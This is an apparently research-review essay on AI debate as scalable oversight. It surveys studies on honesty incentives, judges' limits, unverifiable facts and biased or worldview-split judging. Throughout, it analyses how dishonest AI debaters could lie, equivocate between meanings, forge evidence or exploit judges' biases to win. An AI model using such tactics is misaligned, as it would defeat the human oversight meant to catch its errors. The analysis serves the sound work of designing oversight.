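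Demski uses the larger penalty so that lying loses points on average. Suppose a debate has a 10 percent chance of ending after each statement, and the opponent exposes every lie if it gets another turn. With a penalty of one point, a convincing but false defeater earns an average of 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 points, so a debater with no honest reply left should lie. With a penalty of two points, the same lie earns an average of 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points, so conceding is better.

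Judging the whole debate requires less of the judge in one respect, because the judge may be wrong at first as long as an explanation corrects the mistake. Demski imagines a judge who approves any travel route that the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking its length. Unlike the human oracle, the judge in Demski's game can make this mistake, and the opponent can then point out that the route is too long. Similarly, a judge who misread the medical test might change their mind once Bob counted the healthy people who test positive.

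Debate can settle fewer questions if the judge takes nothing on trust, because the argument must then be short enough to check in full. Demski therefore claims only that debate can handle something like NP, where a proposed solution is easy to check, and leaves open whether it can handle PSPACE.

In the comments, the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that debate also requires at least some good arguments to withstand every false objection. If good arguments, like bad ones, have defeaters that convince the judge, the game gives no way to distinguish an honest debater from a dishonest one. Demski hesitated to assume that such arguments exist, supposing that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could find a convincing objection to anything. Demski hoped instead that honest objections are easier to find during training, but said that spelling this out somewhat reduced Demski's confidence in debate.

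Shah also noted that the larger penalty could protect liars. A debater who exposes a lie gains one point but loses two if the liar then finds a convincing false reply, so conceding may be safer. Demski came to think that the uneven scoring would be useful only in unusual situations.

Another commenter observed that the judge must see that the argument has a flaw, not just understand a description of the flaw. Deciding this is a single step, and at the end of a chain of objections it determines who wins. Demski's assumption is therefore weaker than single-step verifiability because it allows the judge to be corrected, but it still requires the judge to get the last objection right. The chain also has to end while the judge is paying attention. If the first explanation takes ten minutes and each reply takes twice as long as the one before, seven turns take about 21 hours.

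### Letting the debaters change sides

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol called Disagreement Resolution, which gives the models a common goal. Two strong models called consultants answer a question independently. If their answers differ, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, which may be a disputed premise, an inference or a sub-question. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer. In the debate condition, neither consultant may change sides.

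Jiang and colleagues took questions from three difficult multiple-choice collections: GPQA, on graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry; SuperGPQA, on 285 graduate disciplines; and Humanity's Last Exam, on more than 100 subjects. They used two pairs of consultants, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept 620 cases in which exactly one consultant initially answered correctly. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

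| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | 19.6 percent |
| The judge reads a debate with fixed sides | 49.2 percent |
| The judge reads two independent arguments | 57.0 percent |
| The judge reads a Disagreement Resolution exchange | 62.1 percent |
| Nobody judges, and the stronger consultant's first answer stands | 64.6 percent |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of questions, consultants and judges. But one of the two answers was always right, so choosing at random would have given 50 percent accuracy, and debate did not help these judges choose. Always trusting the stronger consultant would have worked slightly better than Disagreement Resolution.

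The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. In about a third of all cases, the consultant with the right answer abandoned it and both settled on a wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

Stronger judges did about three percentage points better with debate than with Disagreement Resolution, probably because they could follow the conflicting arguments. *When does debate help a weak judge?* similarly reports that, on programming and logic problems, debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability. Some of the judges it did not help summarized the critic's reasoning without engaging with it.

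Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that a dishonest model would undermine both protocols about equally, but they did not test this, and it seems doubtful. In a debate, a dishonest model faces an opponent that gains by exposing it. In Disagreement Resolution, the other consultant tries to reach agreement, and the judge accepts almost any agreement. A dishonest consultant that refuses to change its answer therefore has to persuade only the other consultant. Developers want debate for cases where they cannot assume honesty, so this experiment addresses an easier problem.

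### Counting only the checks that pass

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, limit the risk of accepting a false claim without assuming anything about honesty. A person questions one language model. A persuasive explanation may suggest what to check next, but only the checks that the person carries out count as evidence for the model's claim.

In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that Lee's keynote and panel don't overlap. In each round, the organizer picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. One failed check ends the review. If there are *J* requirements and at least one does not hold, each check has at least a 1/*J* chance of picking one that fails, whatever the model says.

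The organizer can make mistakes too. Let *c* be a lower bound on the probability that they carry out a check correctly, and δ the acceptable risk of approving a false claim. They may accept after *n* passed checks in a row if

(1 − *c*/*J*)ⁿ ≤ δ.

For 100 requirements, *c* = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, *n* is 332 random checks. Checking every requirement twice would take only 200 checks and have a 99 percent chance of finding a conflict. Random checks therefore save no work when a claim may have only one flaw, but they do when a single check is likely to expose any error. For example, a classic test of whether two matrices multiply to a given result catches a wrong result at least half the time. Using assumed error rates, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such tests would let a wrong result through at most 3.3 percent of the time, compared with up to 6.2 percent for one full multiplication by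 hand with the same total effort.

The number *c* expresses single-step verifiability as a probability. Zhang and colleagues require it to hold for every check at every point in the conversation, even if the model gives accurate answers in a confusing form. They note that an average success rate is not evidence that this requirement is met, and they have not tested the requirement with people. Their framework excludes contested judgements because the claim must be definitely true or false.

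They also ran simulations in which one model reviewed another's answers without any prescribed checks. On GPQA questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 101 of 151 right answers and only seven of 47 wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, it accepted 24 of 96 right answers and 134 of 417 wrong ones, so it was at least as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. A stronger reviewer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewing a different model's answers to the same questions, accepted right answers about twice as often as wrong ones.

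### One judgement or many small ones

A judge who rules on a whole debate still has to settle small claims, such as whether a quotation supports the point, whether a reply answers the objection, and whether a debater is avoiding a question. These are leaf claims, although nobody lists them or asks for a verdict on each.

Relying on many judgements helps when the evidence comes from independent sources. Suppose a judge has nine independent pieces of evidence about an answer and reads each correctly 80 percent of the time. The majority of those readings will be right 98 percent of the time, while a judge who decides the debate on a single step with 90 percent reliability will be wrong five times as often. But if the answer depends on a chain of nine steps, the first judge reads them all correctly only 13 percent of the time, and it is much safer to have an opponent pick out a faulty step. Independent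 evidence also doesn't help if the judge misreads all of it for the same reason.

Bowman's version of the agenda needs the judge to be reliable on every step. When an audience member asked what would happen if both debaters were confidently wrong about something important for safety, he replied that the human has to check everything, including the sources of evidence and the logic of the arguments, and that a successful case will often be "pretty close to a proof". He keeps the second debater partly because he does not want to rely on human reasoning being infallible.

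Judging the whole debate also makes mistakes harder to trace. When the judge checks a single step, a developer has a specific question and the judge's answer, and can sometimes compare that answer with an expert's. After a free-text debate, the developer has a transcript and a probability. The New York University researchers knew the right answers, so they were able to review the wrong verdicts by hand. In 38 percent of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29 percent the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition.

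Zhang and colleagues propose that studies of human reviewers record which checks people choose, what evidence they see and why they stop. Similar records from a free-text debate would show whether the judge verified a quotation or just found the debater convincing.

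## When the disputed claim is a fact the judge cannot check

A judge can verify a quotation only if the source text still exists. Some disputes depend on a fact with no such source, such as an unpublished laboratory measurement or a private remark between two people. The simplest example is an unrevealed coin flip, which Irving and colleagues said nobody could usefully debate. They mentioned it briefly, as a condition on debates about material too large for the judge to read, but a short proof establishes their claim and also covers many other facts.

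### Why the truth makes no difference

Someone tosses a coin where the judge can't see it. Alice and Bob both see how it lands, but Alice says heads and Bob says tails. They talk for as long as they like, and then the judge names a winner.

Suppose that Alice can make exactly the same statements whether the coin landed heads or tails, that the same is true of Bob, and that the judge's verdict depends only on what they say. Let J(t) be the probability that the judge rules for Alice after reading the transcript t. Alice chooses a strategy σ to make this probability as high as possible, and Bob chooses a strategy τ to make it as low as possible. If both play as well as they can, Alice wins with probability

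v = max over σ of min over τ of E[J(t)],

where t is the transcript that the two strategies produce and E is the average over any random choices. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the coin. The strategies available are the same for heads and tails, and so is J. Alice's chance of winning is therefore v in both cases.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) defines a debater's chance of winning as the value of a zero-sum game in which the true state of the world limits the arguments each side can make. If two states allow the same arguments, each debater has the same chance of winning in both, whatever rule the judge announces.

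Suppose the judge tends to believe Alice, and v is 0.7. The truthful side wins 70 percent of the time when the coin lands heads and 30 percent when it lands tails. For a fair coin this averages 50 percent, so the truth advantage is zero. A judge who knows the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time can be right 70 percent of the time by always ruling for heads, but needs no debate to do so. Training makes things worse because debaters choose their own answers, so if the judge leans towards heads, both learn to say heads after every toss.

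Longer debates, larger panels and cleverer judges can change v but can't make it depend on the coin. Cross-examination doesn't help either if the debater has worked out a complete story before anyone saves the copy. Questioning catches some human liars because inventing a consistent story is harder than remembering one. But the proof concerns players who keep their stories consistent, and developers want debate to work for very strong debaters.

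### Glimpses and photographs

The result fails if the judge knows something about the fact. Suppose the coin is fair, and the judge sees it through frosted glass and reads it correctly 60 percent of the time. If the judge rules by this glimpse, the truthful side wins 60 percent of the time. Debate cannot raise that average unless the debaters can show the judge something or tell the judge where to look, because what the judge sees differs too little between heads and tails.

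The result also fails if a debater can show something that exists only when the claim is true. Economists define evidence this way. In the *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), a piece of evidence stands for a set of possible states of the world, and an agent can present it only if the true state is in that set. In the lectures' example, one agent can choose whether to prove its type, while another can never prove anything.

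Suppose Alice claims the coin landed heads, Bob claims tails, and a camera photographs the coin whenever it lands heads. The judge rules for Alice if she produces the photograph and for Bob if she doesn't, and is always right, even though Bob offers no evidence. If the camera works only 80 percent of the time, Alice sometimes loses although she is right, and the judge is correct on 90 percent of fair tosses. If it works 10 percent of the time, the judge is correct on 55 percent. Without a photograph, Alice is in the same position as if the coin had landed tails, so her chance of winning with a true claim can exceed her chance with a false one by at most the probability that the camera works.

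The photograph also has to be hard to fake. Vaccari (2023) points out that people can often misreport information at a reasonable cost. If winning is worth more to Alice than a forgery costs her, she can present a photograph in either case, and the proof applies again. A debater rewarded only for winning loses nothing by forging. Something outside the debate therefore has to protect against forgery, as when software checks a debater's quotations against the original text.

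### A cat, a dog and one pixel

Irving and colleagues devised a game in which a tiny amount of evidence that can't be faked helps the judge a lot. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and one of them is randomly chosen to lie about which animal it shows. Both talk to the judge and can draw rectangles to show which part of the picture they mean. Each may reveal only one pixel during the game and can't alter that pixel.

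Suppose the picture shows a cat. Alice says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit this, so he says the animal is a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit the rest of the picture. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, and Alice reveals it and wins.

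Either player can reveal one pixel to expose a lie about any point in the picture, even though one pixel can't show whether the animal is a cat. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob doesn't reveal it to contradict her, the judge can take it as green. The judge can learn the colours of many pixels this way while the players reveal at most two. The judge also has to know what eyes and grass look like.

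Irving and colleagues played the game informally, leaving formal tests for later, and found lying extremely difficult when the players knew how to play. If someone deleted the photograph before the game began, the players could still have the same conversation, but Bob could invent every detail of a dog and nobody could point to a pixel that contradicted him.

### Handwritten digits

"AI safety via debate" describes an experiment with handwritten digits that used programs in place of people. The judge was a classifier trained to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen pen-stroke pixels. The two debating programs took turns revealing such pixels, and before each move they searched through 10,000 simulated continuations.

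In one version, the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and the judge decided only which of the two named digits fitted the pixels better. In the other, the judge could choose any of the ten digits, and the liar won if the choice was wrong.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side's wins, no commitment | Honest side's wins, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
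| 4 | 48.2 percent | 59.7 percent | 85.2 percent |
| 6 | 59.4 percent | 74.4 percent | 88.9 percent |

With six pixels, making the liar commit to a digit accounts for about half of the gain over random pixels, and with four it accounts for more than two thirds. Without that commitment, the liar could adapt its story to whatever the honest side revealed. The version with commitment still favored the liar, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest side if any of the nine lies worked.

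The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only pixels belonging to a stroke. An honest player could have shown that a digit was not an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have ink (white, in these images), but the rule didn't allow it. Most of the strokes in a 5 also fit an 8, so the honest player could reveal little that the liar could not also reveal. For those pairs of digits, the game was close to the debate about the hidden coin.

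### Facts that nobody has time to show

A judge with limited time can leave a fact unchecked even when evidence for it exists. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this with a model in which the world is a list of features. Each debater gives an answer and then truthfully reveals one feature per round for N rounds. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for the features and updates them correctly, except that it ignores the fact that the debaters chose which features to reveal. A debater's reward depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate than the opponent's answer is.

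If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on at most N, the debate reaches the truth, because either debater alone can reveal all the relevant features. If the answer depends on N+1 features, the outcome can be completely wrong. For some questions, the average error is half the range of possible answers.

In one of their examples, the answer is yes only if every feature in a group has the value 1. Suppose the judge must decide whether all ten samples in a batch passed inspection, and initially gives each an even chance of having passed. Alice correctly says that all ten passed. She has to show all ten results, while Bob only has to talk about something else. After five results, the judge puts the probability that all ten passed at 3 percent, and after nine, at 50 percent. If the debate ends there, the judge is still undecided, although Alice is right, every result was genuine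 and the judge made no mistakes.

The usual form of debate avoids this problem. Alice would claim that all ten samples passed, and Bob would have to name one that failed, which takes a single check. The debaters in the model can only reveal features, and Kovařík and Carey expect that letting them make broader claims and holding them to those claims would help a great deal. But this only works if the judge can look up whichever result Bob names. If the record for the seventh sample is missing, Bob can say the seventh failed, and the judge cannot check his claim, as with the hidden coin.

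Kovařík and Carey also suggest reversing the order in which the debaters speak, a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If this changes their rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. Passing the test proves little, though, because a judge who always rules for heads in the coin debate will do so in either order.

When both sides have genuine evidence, a judge may be able to tell who has more without seeing it all. In Heckett and Conitzer's example, a politician wants to know whether past minimum wage increases went with higher or lower productivity. Of the 40 increases, 32 point one way and eight the other. The politician asks two economists, one on each side, for four examples each and checks all eight. Both economists can easily find four, so the examples alone don't show which side has more evidence.

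The politician can instead announce an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven-letter names. The economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit. In one formal version, the politician randomly ranks everything the economists might submit, and the higher-ranked submission wins. If each submits one example, the economist with 32 examples wins 80 percent of the time. If each submits a set of four and the politician ranks whole sets, that economist can choose from 35,960 sets and the other from 70, so the first wins 99.8 percent of the time. The politician still checks only eight examples. This works because neither economist can make up an increase that never happened. The politician must also be right to believe the side with more examples.

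### What economists found about interested parties

Long before anyone proposed AI debate, Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between parties trying to influence a decision maker brings out all the relevant facts. They studied parties who provide verifiable information. They found that a sophisticated decision maker who knows which facts matter and what the parties want may not need competition, because they can treat silence as a bad sign. For a decision maker without this knowledge, competition is not enough in general. It helps more when the parties' interests are strongly opposed, because each then has a reason to supply what the other leaves out.

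Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the condition for all the information to be revealed: whatever the true state, at least one party wants it known. A debate meets this condition if one of the debaters gains by establishing the truth. In the coin debate, when the coin lands heads, Alice wants the judge to know, but she has no verifiable evidence to offer.

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that "surprisingly little provability is needed" if the decision maker knows that the speakers want different things, because one of them will then always have a reason to correct a mistaken inference.

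Suppose Alice and Bob are arguing over a reading in a notebook, a whole number from 0 to 99. Alice benefits from a high number and Bob from a low one. The judge accepts Alice's number unless Bob proves it too high. The true reading is 47. If Bob can refute any higher number, Alice does best to say 47, and nobody has to prove that the reading was exactly 47. If water damage leaves only the first digit legible, Bob can refute 50 but not 49, so Alice says 49. If neither digit is legible, she says 99. The judge's possible error grows as the evidence gets worse, and with no evidence the true reading no longer affects the verdict.

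Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that experts can sometimes reveal everything without any evidence. Suppose a ministry needs to know the best size and site for a reservoir, and an engineer and a landowner both know the answers. The engineer wants it larger than it should be but doesn't care where it goes, and the landowner wants it farther away but doesn't care about its size. The ministry can ask the engineer about the site and the landowner about the size, and neither has a reason to lie. Battaglini proved that full revelation is generally possible when the unknown has more than one dimension, however strongly the experts' interests conflict, but is not generally possible when it has only one.

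Debaters can't use this method because they gain only by winning, so they share none of the judge's interests. A developer could give them some common interest, but Irving and colleagues warn that rewarding both debaters for seeming honest would let them agree on false statements that sound consistent.

Real disputes usually mix claims that a judge can check with claims that the judge can't. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) tested language models in a game with both kinds of claim, using settings based on recruitment, insurance claims and used-car listings. A sender knows the facts and describes them, and a receiver can check a limited number of claims before estimating the truth. The sender receives a penalty if a perfectly reliable check contradicts its description. The senders moved between making up checkable facts, exaggerating uncheckable ones and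 leaving things out, depending on how much the receiver could verify.

In the insurance example, the sender reports a genuine laboratory test, omits the patient's risk factors and focuses on the symptoms. The receiver notices the omission but misinterprets it and assesses the claim too favourably. The game has no second sender to point out the missing risk factors. A debate opponent would gain by mentioning them, but that would help only if the judge could confirm them.

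### An unpublished measurement

Suppose Alice's argument about a drug depends on a laboratory measurement from March. She says the result was 4.1 milligrams per litre, and Bob says it was 2.9. The laboratory never published the result, and the judge has no idea which figure is more likely. If neither debater can produce any evidence, the judge is in the same position as with the coin.

The debate rules have to assign the burden of proof for claims that nobody can check. These claims are as useful to a liar as claims that judges misread. If the judge accepts them, a dishonest Alice can hide a falsehood in one. If the judge rejects them, a dishonest Bob can defeat a true conclusion by steering the debate to one. Rejecting them is safer because the judge will miss some true conclusions but won't reward false ones. An honest Alice then has to build her case without the March measurement or find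 a way to make it checkable.

If Bob is honest, he can say that nobody in the debate can establish what the laboratory measured. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In their holiday example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob could defeat this by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. In a game such as Go, a debater might say that the game is too long to settle in a debate of 100 moves, and prove it by holding out for 100 moves against an opponent trying to win sooner.

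For the March measurement, Alice can refute the claim of ignorance by producing the notebook page. The judge then only has to decide whether she has produced it, which is much easier than deciding what the laboratory measured. Kovařík and Carey's framework similarly lets a judge ignore uninformative debates. But a model that knows the result and can't prove it has no way to pass it on.

Irving and colleagues point out that debate is also useless if the best strategy is always to say that nobody can know. A developer would notice if debaters said this all the time, but would find it harder to notice a particular case where evidence existed and the opposing debater failed to find it.

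Alice can also look for traces of the measurement, such as the instrument's log, an order for reagents, an email to a colleague or a later grant report that repeats the figure. Each may be unlikely to survive, but there may be many. If ten traces each have an independent 10 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 65 percent. A trace helps only if it would have been different had the result been 2.9. An order for reagents shows that someone planned an experiment but not what it found.

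Sometimes a debater has evidence but isn't allowed to disclose it, for example because it is in a patient's medical record. Cryptographic methods can prove some claims without revealing why they are true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether AI oversight can do the same for claims about a black box that the judge can only query. Adding an opposing debater can greatly reduce what the judge has to check, but the paper finds that it doesn't allow the decisive evidence to stay secret. A debater that can't disclose its evidence may therefore be no better off than one that has none, unless the judge trusts someone else to inspect it.

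The debaters can also ask for an experiment. In Kovařík and Carey's framework, the judge performs one experiment after the arguments end, and the debate determines which one. The laboratory could measure the sample again, if any of it is left. A new result of 4.1 wouldn't prove that the notebook said 4.1 in March, but Alice's argument about the drug probably depends on the concentration, not on what the notebook said.

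The judge may not have to order an experiment in every dispute, since the possibility of one can deter lies, much as the unspent pixel does. This deterrent is weak if the lie is more plausible than the truth. Suppose a liar wins 90 percent of the disputes that the judge doesn't test. If the judge tests a random 10 percent, and the tests always expose the lie, the liar still wins 81 percent overall. Honesty becomes the better strategy only when the judge tests more than 44 percent. But if a tested dispute counts eight times as much towards the debaters' rewards as an untested one, testing 10 percent is enough.

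A claim about a private conversation is harder to check because nobody can rerun the conversation. There may be indirect evidence, such as a calendar entry, a later message, or something one person did the next day that makes sense only if the other had told them the disputed information. If there is no such evidence and the judge has no reason to trust either person's memory, an honest debater can say only that the judge has no way to know whether the claim is true.

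## When the disputed claim is a judgement call

A judge can have every relevant fact and still be unsure about a judgement call, such as whether a letter is rude, a study is well designed or a policy is fair. Technical questions also involve judgement calls. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of testing an AI system for bad behaviour. The tester has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the system did, even though the work looks routine.

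### Comparing answers

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in their physics debates, because a claim's truth can depend on how it is read. Their example is "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false because France has no king. They therefore had the judge pick the better of two answers to a question, rather than rule on whether a claim is true. If Alice answers "No, he has hair" and Bob answers "France has no king", the judge can prefer Bob's answer without working out whether Alice's is strictly false. In each round, both debaters list sub-questions with their answers, and each may propose a different answer to one of the opponent's sub-questions.

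Comparison also suits questions of quality, since people can often say which of two translations reads better without being able to say whether either is good. But the judge still needs some idea of what "better" means. Under the earlier rules from Barnes and colleagues, the judge decided whether a claim together with an objection was more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. One answer can be more accurate but less helpful than another, and then the judge has to decide which matters more.

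Some of the physics problems were worded so loosely that even the debaters weren't sure which answer was correct. Barnes and Christiano added a neutral "question-definer", whom either debater could ask what the problem meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judge and could read other problems from the same set, but didn't see the debate or the answer.

A question-definer works well when the meaning is a convention, such as whether to ignore friction, but badly for "Is this policy fair?" Defining "fair" as giving everyone the same amount, or as giving more to those who need more, often decides the answer. Barnes and Christiano introduced the role to keep arguments about wording out of their experiments, not to settle what fairness is.

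### A word that changes meaning

A dishonest debater can also use one phrase in two senses and defend whichever sense suits the current round. Barnes and colleagues saw this in a debate about an iceberg that contains an air pocket and floats in a tub of water. Alice, the dishonest debater, argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, and the water spills over. The water level stays the same, as it does when the ice cube with the air bubble melts.

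Suppose the iceberg weighs 900 grams and has 500 cubic centimetres of air, all below the waterline. Together the ice and air push aside 900 cubic centimetres of water, and the ice accounts for 400 of that. When the air escapes, water fills the hole, and the ice sinks until it pushes aside 900 cubic centimetres by itself.

| What "the iceberg's displacement" means | Before the air escapes | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase raise the water level? |
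|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice below the waterline | 400 | 900 | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and air below the waterline | 900 | 900 | No | Yes |

Alice's argument needs a meaning with a "yes" in both of the last two columns, and neither meaning has that. But Bob can dispute only one step. If he disputes that the displacement increases, Alice says she meant the ice alone. If he disputes that an increase would make the water spill, she says she meant the ice and the air. Either way, the disputed step is true under the meaning she gives, so the judge rules correctly on the leaf and Alice wins with a false conclusion. Bob can try to explain the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably in the few hundred characters he had.

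Cross-examination removes Alice's advantage because Bob can ask a saved copy of her what the phrase means before he chooses which step to dispute. If the copy says that the phrase covers only the ice, Bob disputes the step from displacement to spilling. If it says that the phrase covers the air too, he disputes the increase. He can also ask several copies and show the judge any contradiction between their answers. If a copy refuses to give a clear answer, Bob can quote the refusal when Alice next relies on the phrase.

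The judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time. Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues suggested going back to the disputed phrase whenever an answer surprises the opponent, and replaying the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep asking to go back.

Cross-examination makes Alice keep to one meaning but can't show that it is the right one. If she always uses "fair" to mean that everyone gets the same amount, her copies will all agree, but the judge still has to decide whether that meaning fits the question.

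### True claims that mislead

Suppose Alice says a hotel suits a guest who uses a wheelchair. She supports this with three claims: the entrance has a ramp, the lift reaches every floor, and the owners refitted the bathrooms this year. All three are true, but the bathroom doors are too narrow for a wheelchair. If Bob has to dispute one of the three claims, he loses.

To fix this, Barnes and Christiano add a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything both debaters have said in that round. They call this the meta-debate. Bob can choose to continue the debate on that question and point out that a guest who can't get into the bathroom gains nothing from the refit. The next round is then about the doors, which someone can measure.

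In many judgement calls, the debaters agree on all the facts and disagree only about which conclusion they support. Two critics may agree that a novel has a slow opening and a brilliant ending and still differ on whether it is good. The whole dispute then takes place in the meta-debate, which may never reach a claim as easy to check as the width of a door.

### What 80 percent agreement implies

If a debate ends at a judgement call on which 80 percent of informed people would give the same verdict, the truth advantage depends on what makes a verdict right.

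| Leaf that 80 percent accept | What makes the answer right | Truth advantage with one judge | With a majority of eleven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| This letter sounds rude | What informed readers would say | +60 points | +98 points |
| Light waves need a medium to travel through | How light behaves | −60 points | −98 points |
| It is fairer to treat the youngest patient first | Disputed | Undefined | Undefined |

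For the letter, a debater who defends the right answer wins 80 percent of the time. For light, the majority is wrong, so the wrong answer wins 80 percent of the time. A developer can't tell from the verdicts alone which row a question belongs in. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement and contested values as separate bottlenecks in human supervision, and the two need different treatment.

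### When informed opinion settles the answer

How a letter sounds to its readers is a fact about those readers, so a large enough sample of their verdicts reveals the answer. The sampling rule from doubly-efficient debate therefore fits this kind of leaf exactly. The truth advantage shrinks as opinion becomes more even. If only 52 percent of readers find the letter rude, the advantage is 4 points with one judge and about 11 with eleven. The most useful answer in that case is that readers are split, which a debater can convey by stating the share who find the letter rude.

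The hard part is deciding who counts as informed. Someone who has just watched two skilled debaters argue about a letter may no longer react to it as an ordinary reader would. A developer could instead ask people who know the relevant facts but haven't seen the debate. But sometimes people need an argument to become informed, as when someone misses a sarcastic line until another reader points it out. The developer has to decide whether the verdict before or after the argument is correct. If it is the verdict after, debaters gain by changing people's judgements as well as by predicting them.

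### When there is a right answer and people share a bias

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgement on others is systematically flawed. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. They widely accepted it without supporting evidence until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it.

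In 1880, a debater who denied that the aether exists would probably have lost, and a larger panel of physicists would have made the loss more certain. Training on those verdicts would have taught both debaters to say that it exists. Irving's present-day example is that people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work. Many organisations plan to have AI systems do safety research, so leaves about whether a scheme works may be common. An experiment eventually corrected the physicists, but a developer who wrongly approves an AI system might learn of the mistake only after releasing it.

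Letting judges do their own research doesn't necessarily help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw GPT-4's answers and could check them online, and half also got research guidance from the same model. After doing their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance gave no overall benefit. Nobody argued against the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether an opponent could correct the judges' bias.

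In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, from 650 candidates. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave a first verdict, then questioned either two opposing GPT-4o debaters for three rounds or a single consultant, whom the researchers had randomly assigned the right or wrong answer. The study included 448 sessions of each kind.

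| Judges and format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2 percent | 71.1 percent |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4 percent | 56.0 percent |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0 percent | 69.0 percent |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3 percent | 64.3 percent |

Across both groups, the debater with the true answer won 70.1 percent of the sessions, a truth advantage of 40 points. The judges' first verdicts alone would have given an advantage of 26 points, so debate added about 14. For sceptical judges, the difference between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

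The groups were almost equally accurate before the debates, so a judge's general view of the pandemic did little to predict how they would rule on a particular claim. The topic was controversial, but the individual claims were mostly factual, and debaters could cite articles about them. The results are therefore better evidence about mistaken beliefs than about clashing worldviews.

Debate seems to correct judges less often when they start out confident. When a judge's first verdict was wrong, debate corrected it 62 percent of the time if their confidence was below 40 percent, half the time if it was 40 to 70 percent, and a third of the time if it was above 70 percent. A shared bias tends to produce confident mistakes, the kind debate corrected least often. Rahman and colleagues didn't train their debaters to win, and training might make the dishonest side better at finding these mistakes.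 Google DeepMind cautions that telling persuasive arguments from sound ones may be much harder for a language model where no objective answer exists than in mathematics.

### When people divide by worldview

A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post argued that debate won't settle the things people argue about most, because those disagreements come from different worldviews, and each worldview is nearly self-consistent. Wrong beliefs come in sets, so someone who meets a contradiction can use other beliefs to explain it away. The commenter imagines an atheist who tells a Christian that God doesn't explain how life began, because God would be even more complex than the first living thing. The Christian replies that God is perfectly simple, and that simple things are more powerful than complex ones. Debaters could narrow the dispute to whether that is true, but judges would disagree about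 that just as they do about God.

Breaking a question into smaller claims does not settle it if each side's supporters also reject the other side's smallest claims. A developer can still count how often each side wins, but the count measures the judges' preferences. If 80 percent of one panel of judges and 30 percent of another prefer treating the youngest patient first, training a separate model on each panel's decisions will produce models that give opposite answers.

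*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) shows the same effect with an automated judge. Two AI debaters, an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist", argued about whether free will exists, with ten debates for each configuration of the judge. When the judge scored only logic, it rejected the Supernaturalist's arguments. When it scored only ethics, using a duty-based theory, the Supernaturalist won most of the debates with the same general arguments, because it presented free will as a condition of moral responsibility. Ten debates is a small sample, but one would expect this reversal when the scoring standard decides the question.

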